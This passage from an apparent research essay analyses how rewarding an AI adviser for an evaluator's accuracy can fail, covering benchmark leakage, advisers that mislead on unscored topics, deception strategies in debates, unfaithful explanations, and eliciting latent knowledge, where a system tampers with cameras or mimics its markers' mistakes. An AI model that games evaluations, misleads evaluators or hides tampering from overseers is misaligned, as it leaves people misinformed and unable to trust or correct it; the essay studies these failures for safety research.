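The idea comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. Here it keeps the analyst from learning much about any one case in the holdout. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of accurate answers can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of failed checks grows no faster than roughly the square of that size. When they repeated the experiment with Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about four percentage points of the true accuracy.

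A developer could adapt this by drawing a practice set and a secret set from the same pool. The adviser would be rewarded for its gain on the practice set unless its gain on the secret set differed by more than a threshold. It could still be over-rewarded by up to about that threshold. Training also favours messages that do unusually well on the practice set, so the budget might run out quickly.

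The proof also requires a very large secret set. To keep the error in the gain to at most 0.1 with 95% confidence over a million messages, the formula given by Dwork and colleagues requires about 11 million secret questions, even with a budget of one. The formula is probably far too cautious, since their experiment worked with a holdout of 10,000, but a developer with a few thousand questions would be relying on experiments rather than the proof.

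Drawing fresh questions each time is simpler if the pool is large and the evaluator is an AI model that needs little compute to answer. The adviser may still learn the whole pool eventually, as the pilots did, but that is a problem only if the developer cares about questions outside the pool.

### The gap between public and held-back questions

Comparing language models' scores on public and private questions gives some idea of how much secrecy matters. In *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks that required them to find and use outside software tools. They had split the tasks at random into 500 public and 500 private ones. Nineteen models did better on the public tasks, and the gaps ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 percentage points. The average gap was 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for the open-source models.

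Some models may have been trained on the public tasks, but the public half could also be slightly easier by chance. At a pass rate of 65%, a random split of this size typically produces a difference of about three points, and every model was tested on the same split. Chance doesn't easily explain why OpenAI's models had larger gaps than the rest, although models from one company may do well on the same tasks. Bandi and colleagues treat the gaps as a reason to investigate, not as evidence that anyone trained on the tasks.

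A developer can test models on both the public and private problems before publishing any, to help determine whether a later gap in scores comes from an uneven split. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, kept all 820 problems private until they had tested their models, then released 615. If a later model does much better on the released problems than on the other 205, and earlier models did not, an uneven split is unlikely to be the reason.

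Small private sets provide very little information. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports results for 48 of the hardest problems then in the benchmark. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems that OpenAI had access to and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had held back. Even this 30-point gap was not statistically significant, and leaked answers would have produced a gap in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar gap for an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, so the held-back problems may have been easier.

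Another test is to change familiar tasks slightly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares results on 89 programming tasks with results on modified versions of them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The modified tasks may have been harder, but the study also found more direct signs that test material had leaked. On nine of 63 other tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's output included what seemed to be rules from the hidden tests, although neither its instructions nor its tools had supplied them. The same happened with its predecessor on one task. These counts are approximate because an AI judge identified the cases and a model could sometimes guess a sensible rule.

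People can also fit their work to a set of questions by choosing the finished system that scores best on it. *NitiBench+* (2026) cites an audit of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, which found companies testing dozens of private versions and publishing the best. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives one competitor's record of a contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website. The entry with the best public score, 0.856, scored 0.832 on the private questions, while the entry with the best private score, 0.860, was only average on the public ones. Luck could account for differences of this size, since the public score came from a few hundred questions, but anyone choosing by that score would still have picked the wrong entry.

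### Letting an adversary choose

A developer could have someone read the message and look for questions on which it has misled the evaluator, instead of drawing questions at random. The table shows the average gain per scored question for the three module messages, and for sending no message, under four ways of choosing the questions.

| How the developer chooses | Message A | Message B | Message C | No message |
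|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always modules 1 to 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Random draw from all twenty | 0.09 | 0.045 | −0.09 | 0 |
| Adversary picks the worst module | −0.39 | −0.39 | −0.39 | 0 |
| Adversary picks the worse group of ten, then a random draw from it | 0.09 | 0 | −0.27 | 0 |

An adversary who knows all the answers can find a damaging mistake that a random draw would probably miss. But the adversary can also find something to punish in almost any advice about uncertain matters. In the third row, honest advice does as badly as the false generalisation, and the adviser does best to send nothing. Letting the adversary choose only a broad topic, and drawing the questions at random within it, solves this problem in this example, and Message A then wins by more than under a uniform draw.

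An adversary can also give the evaluator a reason to misreport. If the adversary always scores the evaluator on her most confident answer, she loses nothing by answering the other questions carelessly. Decision markets have a similar weakness. *Securities Based Decision Markets* notes that no scoring rule can guarantee honest forecasts if the organisation using the market always takes the action with the best forecast.

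The developer could combine the two methods by using the adversary's question half the time and a uniform draw the other half, then dividing each score by the probability of drawing its question. The expected reward is then the plain average again. But in a pool of 1,000, the adversary's question has about a 50% chance of being drawn, and dividing by that chance shrinks its effect on the reward to almost nothing. The adversary is still useful for finding mistakes and suggesting questions to add to the pool.

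A secret fixed set avoids these problems on its first use. If the developer drew it at random and the adviser knows nothing about it, the adviser has the same incentive as under a fresh draw. A fixed set also makes comparisons between advisers fairer, since they all face the same questions. These advantages fade as the developer reuses the set and its contents leak.

### What a random draw can't fix

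A uniform draw gives a question about whether the bridge is about to collapse the same weight as any other. If the pool has 10,000 questions and only one is about the collapse, a sample of 740 has a 7.4% chance of including it. A larger sample would include it more often, but the adviser's incentive would stay the same. If the engineer gives collapse a credence of 1% and a warning would correctly raise it to 90%, the warning would reduce her Brier penalty on that question by about 0.97. But if the warning takes up the space of ten routine facts that would each improve her score by 0.1, the adviser scores better by leaving it out.

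The developer can correct this by drawing questions about grave dangers more often. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 questions concern possible causes of collapse, and the developer draws 10 of those and 90 of the rest. Each of the 20 then has a 50% chance of being drawn, against 0.9% for each of the others. If the developer adds up the gains without reweighting them, each question about collapse counts about 55 times as much as each of the others, on average. This works only for dangers that somebody has written a question about.

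Random drawing doesn't stop the adviser from creating one false belief to produce several true ones either. The false alarm about module 3 gained 1.5 in total over the first ten modules. If the adviser adds the true statement that two of modules 11 to 20 are safe, it gains another 0.9 and averages 0.12 a question, compared with 0.09 for message A. Because the expected reward is an average over the pool, a lie can still raise it by improving enough other beliefs.

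Drawing the questions at random and in secret does not help with topics that are missing from the pool. If the pool has no questions about the piers, the summary that misled the engineer about them earns its full reward on every draw. Drawing 74,000 questions instead of 740 would only give a more precise measurement of the gain on the other topics. Random draws also miss the danger of using modules 3 and 7 together if every question is about a single module.

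Secrecy makes such omissions harder to notice, because outsiders can't check the questions as they could check a public list. The developer can restore part of this checking by publishing the list of topics and keeping only the questions secret. It can also publish each batch of questions after its last use, so that other engineers can point out wrong answers and missing subjects before the developer writes the next batch.

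## Experiments on whether gains reach unscored questions

When several messages earn an adviser the same reward, the reward can't determine which one the adviser will learn to send, so researchers have to measure how the evaluator's unscored beliefs change. If those beliefs improve, the gain has transferred. They stay the same if the adviser neglects them and get worse if it sends false generalisations.

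Gains can reach unscored questions in two ways. A single message may improve beliefs about unscored questions as well as scored ones, for example by explaining how water damages steel. An adviser may also learn habits from the scored questions that make its later messages about other questions more useful. Experiments with simulated listeners have tested the first kind of transfer, and experiments with debates have tested the second. Experiments on explanations involve some of both.

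### Useful falsehoods in a signalling game

In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) simulated a game called a signalling bandit. A listener has to choose one of three objects, and a speaker who knows every object's worth can send one message first. There are nine possible objects, one for each combination of three colours and three shapes. Green adds 2 to an object's worth, red adds 0 and blue adds −2. A circle adds 1, and the other two shapes add 0 and −1. The message gives a value for one colour or shape, and it can be false. The listener believes it, has no opinion about the other colours and shapes, and usually picks the object that then seems best.

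Suppose the listener must choose between a green object worth 1, which has the worst shape, and two blue objects worth −1 and −2. The speaker could truthfully say that green is worth 2, or falsely say that the worst shape is worth 2. In the simulation, either message leads the listener to choose the green object more than 99% of the time. But the listener may use the same belief in other choices. Averaged over all 84 possible sets of three objects, the listener picks objects worth 1.28 after hearing the truth about green, 0 after hearing nothing, and −0.64 after hearing the falsehood. Similarly, the security manager's messages A and C earned the same reward on the scored modules but had opposite effects on the rest.

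Sumers and colleagues compared three kinds of speaker, whose names are simplified here. The informer picks true statements at random. The steerer tries to get the listener to choose the best object. The helper tries to maximize the average value of the listener's choice. The steerer and the helper can plan for the three objects on offer or for all nine.

| Speaker | Plans for | True messages | Worth of choice among the objects on offer | Worth of choice over all 84 sets |
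|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informer | – | 100% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Steerer | Three on offer | 33% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| Helper | Three on offer | 36% | 1.28 | 0.52 |
| Steerer | All nine | 44% | – | 0.75 |
| Helper | All nine | 53% | – | 0.95 |

When the speaker planned only for the objects on offer, about two-thirds of its messages were false. Compared with the listener's results with the informer, the listener did more than twice as well on those objects and slightly worse in general. The general loss looks small partly because the informer is a weak baseline, since a third of its true messages, such as "red is worth 0", are no use to the listener.

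The speakers in the table choose their messages somewhat erratically, but Sumers and colleagues also simulated perfectly consistent ones. A consistent helper that planned for the three objects on offer told the truth 49% of the time. The listener's choices were worth 1.67 on those objects and 0.71 in general, which is better than with the informer. When the helper planned for all nine objects, it always said that green is worth 2, and the listener averaged 1.28.

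These results show both transfer and false generalisation. On average, the tailored messages left the listener better off in other choices than no message would have, but much worse off than the best true message would have. Some individual messages did harm.

Even when the steerer planned for all nine objects and was perfectly consistent, half its messages were false, because its reward depended only on the best object, the green circle. The false message "circles are worth 2" leads the listener to the green circle as reliably as "green is worth 2" does, but it is much less helpful when no green circle is on offer. Widening the set of options therefore does not prevent false messages if the reward depends on only one option.

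*How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) considers a listener who will face H choices in total. A speaker planning for all of them gives the present choice a weight of 1/H and the unknown later ones a weight of 1 − 1/H. In simulations, instructions worked better than descriptions of what features are worth when H was small, but descriptions were much more useful for later choices. We can apply this formula to the consistent helper. Its tailored messages are worth

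1.67/H + 0.71(1 − 1/H)

per choice, against 1.28 for "green is worth 2". With one choice, tailoring wins. With two, it loses, by 1.19 to 1.28. A developer who scores even a few unpredictable questions may therefore change which message is best, at least if the messages are this different.

*Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which people sent messages in a similar game. When the truth of a message conflicted with its usefulness for the listener's choice, participants gave up some of one for some of the other instead of always putting the same one first. Their behavior didn't quite match that of any of the simulated speakers.

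*How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (2024) used the same game in an early experiment with language models. Models from the LLaMA, Mixtral and GPT families chose among messages that varied in truth and helpfulness, such as true but unhelpful or false but helpful. Training on human feedback improved both honesty and helpfulness. Asking smaller models to reason step by step made them more helpful but often less honest. The models are several generations old, so the result is mainly evidence that a model can become more helpful at its immediate task while becoming less truthful.

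None of this work shows how much useful falsehoods harm people. The listeners in the 2021 simulations believed everything they heard and could receive only one message. Sumers and colleagues also measured the value of the listener's choices, not the accuracy of its beliefs, and false beliefs can still lead to good choices.

### Debates selected for truth or for persuasion

An adviser that learns from only a few scored questions may develop habits that suit only those questions. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, using debates about short stories. Two copies of a language model read a story and argued for opposite answers to a question about it. A third copy acted as judge and chose an answer after seeing the arguments but not the story.

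Each debater followed a strategy, a written instruction such as "You use data to help your argument" or "You lie". The researchers began with 35 strategies in seven families, including rationality, emotional appeal and deception. They ran 20 rounds of selection. In each round the strategies competed, the worse half of each family dropped out, and a language model wrote new variants of the survivors. (One family, of deliberately inept strategies, worked the other way round so that it would stay bad.)

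The researchers ran this process with two goals. Selection for persuasion rewarded a strategy when the judge believed the debater using it, whether or not that debater was right. Selection for truth rewarded a pair of strategies when the judge reached the correct answer. The second goal is close to rewarding an adviser for an evaluator's accuracy, except that two debaters earn the reward together.

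The researchers used 3, 5, 10 or 100 questions for selection, then tested the 15 highest-rated strategies or pairs on an equal number of new questions. The table gives the gap in percentage points, calculated as accuracy on the selection questions minus accuracy on the new ones. A positive gap means that the strategies did worse on the new questions. The models came from the Qwen 2.5 family and had 7, 32 or 72 billion parameters, which are the numbers set during training.

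| Questions | 7B, persuasion | 7B, truth | 32B, persuasion | 32B, truth | 72B, persuasion | 72B, truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.27 | 11.67 | 1.52 | 3.33 | −7.11 | 2.59 |
| 5 | −2.77 | 4.67 | −1.92 | 0.00 | −2.27 | −6.00 |
| 10 | −1.08 | 4.75 | 0.04 | 2.45 | −0.71 | 2.33 |
| 100 | −0.37 | 0.22 | −0.29 | −1.90 | −0.41 | 2.77 |

Selection for persuasion had the lower gap in ten of the twelve conditions. Selection for truth had the lower gap in the other two, the 32B model on 100 questions and the 72B model on five. Reedi's thesis on the same experiments, *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, reports that persuasion's advantage was statistically significant in eight of the twelve.

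But a lower gap isn't always better. A gap of −6 means that the strategies did six points better on the new questions, most likely because those questions were easier. Persuasion's gap is still closer to zero than truth's in nine conditions. The three exceptions are the 7B model on 100 questions, the 32B model on five and the 72B model on three. The two conditions where truth had the lower gap are not among them.

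A small gap also doesn't mean that the judge was accurate. Selection for persuasion never uses the correct answers, so it can't fit them directly. A strategy that made the judge guess at random would have a gap of zero on average. To know which method is better, we need the accuracies themselves, which Reedi and colleagues plot but don't tabulate. They report that selection for truth often had higher accuracy on the selection questions, while selection for persuasion often matched or beat it on the new ones. This supports their conclusion better than the gaps do, but it doesn't show that selection for persuasion was better in every condition.

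The smallest sets are also very noisy, because with only three new questions, each is a third of the test. The reported margins of error appear to come from resampling the 15 selected strategies, so they reflect differences among strategies but not chance in which questions were chosen. With 100 questions, no gap exceeded three points in either direction.

There is some evidence that persuasive strategies helped the judge. For the 7B model with ten questions, a strategy's rating in the persuasion tournament had a 0.89 correlation with the judge's accuracy on new questions. But this correlation includes the deliberately inept strategies, which could account for much of it. In the 7B run with 100 questions, the deception family overtook the rationality family in the last two rounds. Reedi and colleagues warn against using persuasion as the only goal because it can encourage deception.

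The positive gaps under selection for truth look like a mild form of teaching to the test. Strategies that happened to suit the few selection questions survived, and some of their advantage disappeared on new questions. The judge heard a new debate about each question and carried no beliefs over from the others, so this isn't false generalisation in the sense of message C. The new questions came from the same reading test as the old ones, so the experiment resembles drawing scored questions at random from a pool, and we can't infer from it what would happen on a topic missing from the pool.

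### Rewarding explanations that help a reader predict

An explanation can affect a reader's beliefs about many situations. If an AI system says it recommended closing a bridge because of corrosion, the reader will expect a different recommendation for a similar bridge without corrosion. Researchers can alter the input and check whether the explanation helped a reader predict the system's new answer. They call an explanation's ability to do this counterfactual simulatability.

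*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to pick two shows from a list of fourteen and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, in all 30 responses, and wrote in its reasoning that it chose the show for its popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses, although a reader who trusted the reasoning would have expected no change.

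Hase and Potts train models to write reasoning that misleads readers less often. In their main experiment, they insert a cue into a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers.

1. The model answers the question with and without the cue, writing out its reasoning each time.
2. A second model, called the simulator, reads the reasoning and answer from the version with the cue. It predicts what the first model answered without the cue.
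3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning until the simulator gets it right, or gives up after ten attempts.
4. The researchers train the first model to produce reasoning that led to correct predictions and to avoid reasoning that didn't.

They repeat these steps for up to six rounds. They also have the simulator predict from the answer alone, and weight each example by whether the reasoning turned a wrong prediction into a right one or the reverse. Comparing the predictions with and without the reasoning is close to measuring an accuracy gain, with the simulator as the evaluator and a single prediction as the scored set.

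To score the result, Hase and Potts multiply the share of cue-influenced answers that the simulator detects by the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identifies, then take the square root. A simulator scores 0 if it always attributes answers to the cue or never does. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b raised this score by 35 percentage points on problems about whether one sentence follows from another. The test questions were not used in training, so the behavior the model learned carried over to new questions.

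Training on more varied alterations produced a much smaller gain, raising the simulator's accuracy by about 2 points. In this version of the experiment, a language model wrote related questions, for example by changing "most" to "least" or asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. The researchers kept only the questions on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the right answer, so the simulator couldn't succeed by answering for itself.

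The difference isn't surprising, because in the cue experiment the reasoning only has to show whether one particular sentence mattered, which is nearly the question the simulator has to answer. When the alterations vary, the reasoning can't be tailored to the change the reader will ask about, so it has to convey something more general about how the model reached its answer. A gain of 2 points is still transfer, but a developer who tested only planted cues would have greatly overestimated the amount.

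Training also didn't make the model's reasoning more faithful about cues that pushed it away from an answer. The training cues had all pushed it towards one, so on its own this failure is neglect. But a reader who had learned to trust the model's admissions might generalise falsely from them, taking silence about a cue as evidence that the cue had no effect.

A model rewarded for being predictable could also change its answers instead of its explanations. If it always agreed with the professor, it would be easy to predict, just as Carr's biologist could make an ecosystem predictable by burning it. Hase and Potts try to keep the model's answers to the altered questions stable by including some of its existing answers to them in its training.

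### Explanations of behaviour nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues test explanations on a wider range of behaviour. They collect 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. A language model acting as an investigator picks out an odd behaviour in the responses and runs 5 to 15 experiments to find the cause. Each experiment edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

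In one case, a model kept misstating the range of numbers that a piece of code could produce, apparently because the names of the code's two inputs misled it. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

The experiments provide questions with known answers. A claim that an edit changes the behaviour counts as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims are plausible because the investigator thought each edit was worth trying.

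The researchers then trained two models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, in two ways. In one, prediction training, each model learned to answer yes or no to such claims about its own behaviour. Both improved substantially on behaviours that hadn't appeared in training, including some from a different source of prompts, though all the questions had the same yes/no form. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that read the same transcripts without special training. The improvement doesn't seem to have depended on special insight into their own workings. When the researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter models on each other's behaviour as well as their own, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

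Explanation training had worse results. Each model learned to explain its own behaviour, using the investigators' reports as examples. The researchers then tested explanations of new behaviours by giving them to five other models, which judged the yes/no claims. Explanations written before training made no difference. Those written after training helped the weaker of the five models but made the stronger ones less accurate than they had been with the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this drop to confident, specific claims in the explanations that were often wrong.

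The split between weak and strong readers may arise simply because both follow the explanations they are given. Suppose, for illustration, that explanations point to the right answer 70% of the time and readers always follow them. A reader who would otherwise be right 60% of the time gains 10 percentage points, while one who would otherwise be right 80% of the time loses 10. A developer who measured the gain with a weak evaluator could therefore reward explanations that would mislead a better-informed one.

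Another test shows more clearly what the smaller model had learned. The researchers gave each model posts in which someone asked whether they had behaved badly, followed by the user's opinion. The model had to give a verdict and then explain it. The table lists the share of explanations that attributed the verdict to the user's opinion.

| Model | When the opinion had changed the verdict | When it had made little or no difference |
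|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 1% | 1% |
| 8B, after training | 84% | 82% |
| 397B, before training | 0% | 0% |
| 397B, after training | 61% | 31% |

The 8B model had learned to attribute its verdicts to the user's opinion almost regardless of whether the opinion had changed them. If a developer had scored only the verdicts that the opinion changed, the share of correct explanations would have risen from 1% to 84%. Scoring the other verdicts too would have shown that the model had learned little about when to cite the opinion. The 397B model did learn something about this, since it cited the opinion about twice as often when the opinion had changed the verdict as when it had not. Neither model had trained on this kind of test.

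Karvonen and colleagues trained the models to imitate reports and didn't reward them for the readers' accuracy, so the experiment is not a direct test of gaming. It shows that learning to write plausible explanations can leave a reader worse informed about new cases, but not that a reward for accuracy would have the same effect. Rewarding readers' accuracy on varied claims might have discouraged the confident mistakes.

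Karvonen and colleagues compared a short paragraph with a structured report that listed causes, supporting experiments and rejected hypotheses, and found no consistent advantage for the report. The subject of the explanation may matter more than its form. They contrast their result with one by Mayne and colleagues (2026), who found that models' explanations did help others predict the models' behaviour. Those models were explaining how they had classified cases from tables of data, where there are fewer possible causes than in a long conversation.

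Karvonen and colleagues also gave readers information from three tools that examine a model's internal activity. None of the tools improved the readers' overall accuracy. The results for one, which describes that activity in ordinary language, illustrate how much measured accuracy depends on which questions are scored.

| Claims scored | Reader's accuracy, transcript only | Reader's accuracy, with the tool |
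|---|---|---|
| Edits that changed the behaviour | 73% | 63% |
| Edits that made little or no difference | 74% | 81% |

The reader was Claude Opus 4.8, and the tool mainly made it more likely to predict that an edit wouldn't matter. The tool would have seemed to raise the reader's score by 7 points if only the edits that made little difference had been counted, and to lower it by 10 if only the others had been. With both kinds included, the effects roughly cancelled.

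### Testing people on questions outside the scored set

The readers in both of these 2026 studies of explanations were language models. People may respond differently to a confident explanation, and may remember it for longer. Hase and Potts mention a 2020 study by Hase and Bansal that did test people, judging explanations by whether they let users predict a model's behaviour on new inputs.

None of the experiments above rewards an adviser for people's accuracy on one set of questions and then measures those people's beliefs on a separate set. Reedi and colleagues' selection for truth used the most similar reward, but the judge was a model and received new arguments about every test question. The audits of school test scores come closest in whom they tested, but they measured what pupils knew, not how confident pupils were in false beliefs.

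An experiment that combined these features would train one adviser on a fixed list of questions about, say, a bridge deck, and another on questions drawn at random from a pool about the whole bridge. People would read a summary from one of the advisers, or no summary, and then give credences on questions not used in training. These questions would cover the deck, the piers, and how the two affect each other. If the adviser trained on the fixed list had only neglected the piers, its readers would do about as well on the pier questions as people who had read nothing. If it had spread false generalisations, its readers would do worse.

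If Brier penalties have a standard deviation of 0.25, the experiment would need about 390 independent answers from readers of a summary and 390 from people who read nothing to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.05 at the 5% significance level. It would need more answers if each person answered several questions, because someone whom the summary misled about one pier would probably be wrong about the others too. It would also need many different summaries from each adviser, because testing one misleading summary on many readers wouldn't show whether that summary is typical.

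## Whether any set of scored answers can be enough

Every scoring method so far relies on someone who can find out which answers are right. For many questions, nobody can do that before the adviser is paid. A sceptic will point out that these include many of the questions on which good advice matters most.

### Questions without an answer key

The engineer can send a diver to look at the piers, but she can't find out today whether they will survive a flood in thirty years, or whether closing the bridge last winter prevented a collapse. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives similar examples, such as the effects of a policy and political or economic outcomes in the distant future. People have to act on their best guess about all of these.

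Waiting for the outcome doesn't always reveal whether a policy worked. Srinivasan and colleagues imagine a market that forecasts death rates with and without a health programme. Even if the programme works, traders may rightly expect more deaths with it, because governments might adopt it only when many people are already dying. Everyone will eventually learn the death rate, but they won't be able to tell from it whether the programme saved lives.

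Drawing questions at random doesn't solve this, because random sampling requires every question to have some chance of being scored, and unanswerable questions have none. A sample of answerable questions would still be a fair guide if the unanswerable ones were similar. But questions tend to lack answers because they concern rare disasters, distant consequences or faulty instruments, and good advice about routine matters may be weak evidence of good advice about those.

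A developer can use past cases to score some questions whose answers would otherwise take years to learn. It could give the adviser a bridge's records from 2005 and score the evaluator on what had happened to the bridge by 2025. This works less well if the adviser is a language model that has already read about the bridge's collapse, and it doesn't help with new dangers.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

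In the most worrying cases, the adviser knows the answer and nobody else can check it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences protect the diamond, but others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera and produce video that looks just as good.

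A system that predicts the video correctly must have taken the tampering into account, so the owners want to ask it whether the diamond is still there. They can train it to answer such questions in simple cases, where people can tell what happened, and hope that it will also answer honestly in complicated ones. But two very different systems would get perfect scores in training. Christiano and colleagues call them the direct translator, which answers from what it has inferred about the room, and the human simulator, which answers with what it predicts a person would conclude from the video.

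| What happens | What a person concludes from the video | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in full view | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it after hacking the camera | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

Only the third case distinguishes them. Adding that case to the training data would make things worse, because people would mark the true answer as a mistake.

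Installing more cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on this because a capable enough system might find plans that fool every camera. They think it would be dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest for solutions in early 2022, which drew 197 proposals. The judges found a counterexample to each main family of proposals, including several that used the system's internal activity as well as its answers. For instance, some entrants suggested rewarding the system when its answers helped a second AI system with another task. The first system could then hide useful information in its answers to questions that people can't check, without making those answers true. These counterexamples are imagined cases, so they don't show how often a method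 would fail in practice.

### The impossibility theorem

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically and prove that one kind of solution can't exist. Their definitions, in plain words, are below.

- An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the system itself considers most likely. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will occasionally make a decision that is honest but not truthful.
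- A fact is latent for the developers if they can't observe it. Neptune's position was latent for astronomers until Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in 1846. The developers' feedback can depend only on what they observe.
- A training strategy consists of a reward, a way of collecting training data and a learning algorithm.
- A system is robustly capable in a set of situations if it earns the highest reward it can expect in each of them.
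- An evaluation simulator gives whatever answer its marker would consider correct. The human simulator is one example.

Their first result is that, under some technical conditions, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator if the markers make mistakes that the system can learn to predict. Suppose an engineer marks 1,000 answers about piers and wrongly assumes that fresh paint means a pier is sound, which makes her wrong about 50 of them. A system that reports the truth gets 950 marks, while one that predicts her mistakes and gives the answers she will mark correct gets 1,000. If her 50 mistakes were unpredictable, neither system's expected score would be more than about 950, so reporting the truth would be no disadvantage.

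The main theorem assumes that the marker never makes a mistake in training but would make one in some other situation. It also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable systems, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. Under these assumptions, the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

1. In training, the truth and the marker's opinion always coincide, so the same answers are best whether the system aims at one or the other.
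2. There is a possible system that matches the marker's opinion in every situation, inside and outside training.
3. That system earns the highest possible reward in training, so an indifferent strategy may produce it.
4. Outside training, where the marker is wrong, the system gives the marker's wrong answer.

Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to label computer code as correct or faulty. An engineer labels all the training examples correctly, but some code outside the training set has faults too subtle for her to find. The training data doesn't determine whether the system will report those faults or call the code correct, as she would.

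So no training strategy of this kind, which judges a system only by its behaviour, can guarantee an honest system, even with perfect feedback. This result depends heavily on the assumption of indifference, and the theorem wouldn't apply if developers knew that their learning algorithm favoured honest systems.

### From honest answers to an adviser's messages

The theorem is about a system's own answers, whereas our adviser is rewarded according to someone else's beliefs. Part of the argument still applies, because Friedl and colleagues derive their main theorem from a more general result about any two goals that require the same behaviour in training and different behaviour elsewhere. An adviser might learn to bring the engineer's beliefs closer to the truth, or closer to what the people who compiled the answer key would conclude. The same messages serve both goals wherever the key is right,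 so training could produce either adviser.

The first result, about predictable mistakes, is harder to apply here because it assumes that a system's answer doesn't change anything in the world that the reward depends on. An adviser's message changes the engineer's credences, which determine the reward, so the assumption fails. The incentive to exploit a faulty answer key remains, but the proof doesn't cover this case.

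In another respect, the adviser is a harder case than the one in the theorem. With perfect marking, a robustly capable system answers every training question correctly and goes wrong only later. The adviser can mislead the engineer about the piers during training, in the same message that tells her the truth about the deck, and still earn the highest reward.

Honesty in Friedl and colleagues' sense wouldn't be enough either. The summary that misled the engineer about the piers contained only true sentences. An honest system would have told her that the inspection was twelve years old if she had asked, but she had no reason to ask. She could protect herself with a general question, such as whether the summary leaves out anything that would change her mind. An honest system would then mention the date of the inspection, while an evaluation simulator would say whatever she was likely to find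 convincing. Solving the problem of latent knowledge would therefore make an incomplete scored set much less dangerous.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that training may produce a simulator, not that it probably will. Real learning algorithms favour some solutions over others. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simpler patterns first. This could favour honesty if answering from knowledge is simpler than also predicting what a marker will think, or the simulator if the system's knowledge is hard to translate into human terms. Which is simpler may well vary between systems.

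Harris and colleagues tested whether a model trained on poor feedback would behave better if they told it how poor the feedback was. In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. The reward gave some credit for agreeing with wrong answers, and each problem came with a description of how easily the marker could be swayed. After training, they gave the model a description it had never seen in training, which said that the marker could not be swayed at all. The model was then right 73.8% of the time on average, compared with 51.5% for a model trained without descriptions and 48.4% for one trained with shuffled descriptions.

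Results varied widely around the average, with the method working in six of nine runs and failing in the other three. The new setting was also more like training than it sounds, because with the less suggestible markers in training, rejecting a wrong answer already earned more than accepting it.

In the other experiment, the researchers trained a model on politically slanted writing labelled with its slant, then asked it for unbiased writing. A second model rated 64.8% of the results as even-handed, compared with 49.8% without the labels. The figure was 82.0% before any training on slanted writing, so the labels prevented only part of the decline.

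People can easily check one-digit sums, so neither experiment tests whether a model will reveal something its markers can't see. The experiments do suggest that a model's behaviour under a stricter marker depends on details of its training that developers can change.

### Rewards that need no answer key

Defenders of scoring can also reply that a reward doesn't need an answer key. Peer prediction rewards an answer for helping to predict other people's answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to language models. A model called the expert estimates how likely one model's answer is, before and after reading a second model's answer. The second model's reward is the increase in the logarithm of that probability.

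The paper proves that if everyone starts with the same beliefs about which answers are likely, nobody can expect to gain by being the only one to answer dishonestly. A version of this holds for people with different starting beliefs if the group is large and varied enough. In one experiment, the method restored most of the truthfulness that a model with 8 billion parameters had lost when earlier training made it deceptive, although the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. In another comparison, models acting as ordinary judges did worse than guessing when facing deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

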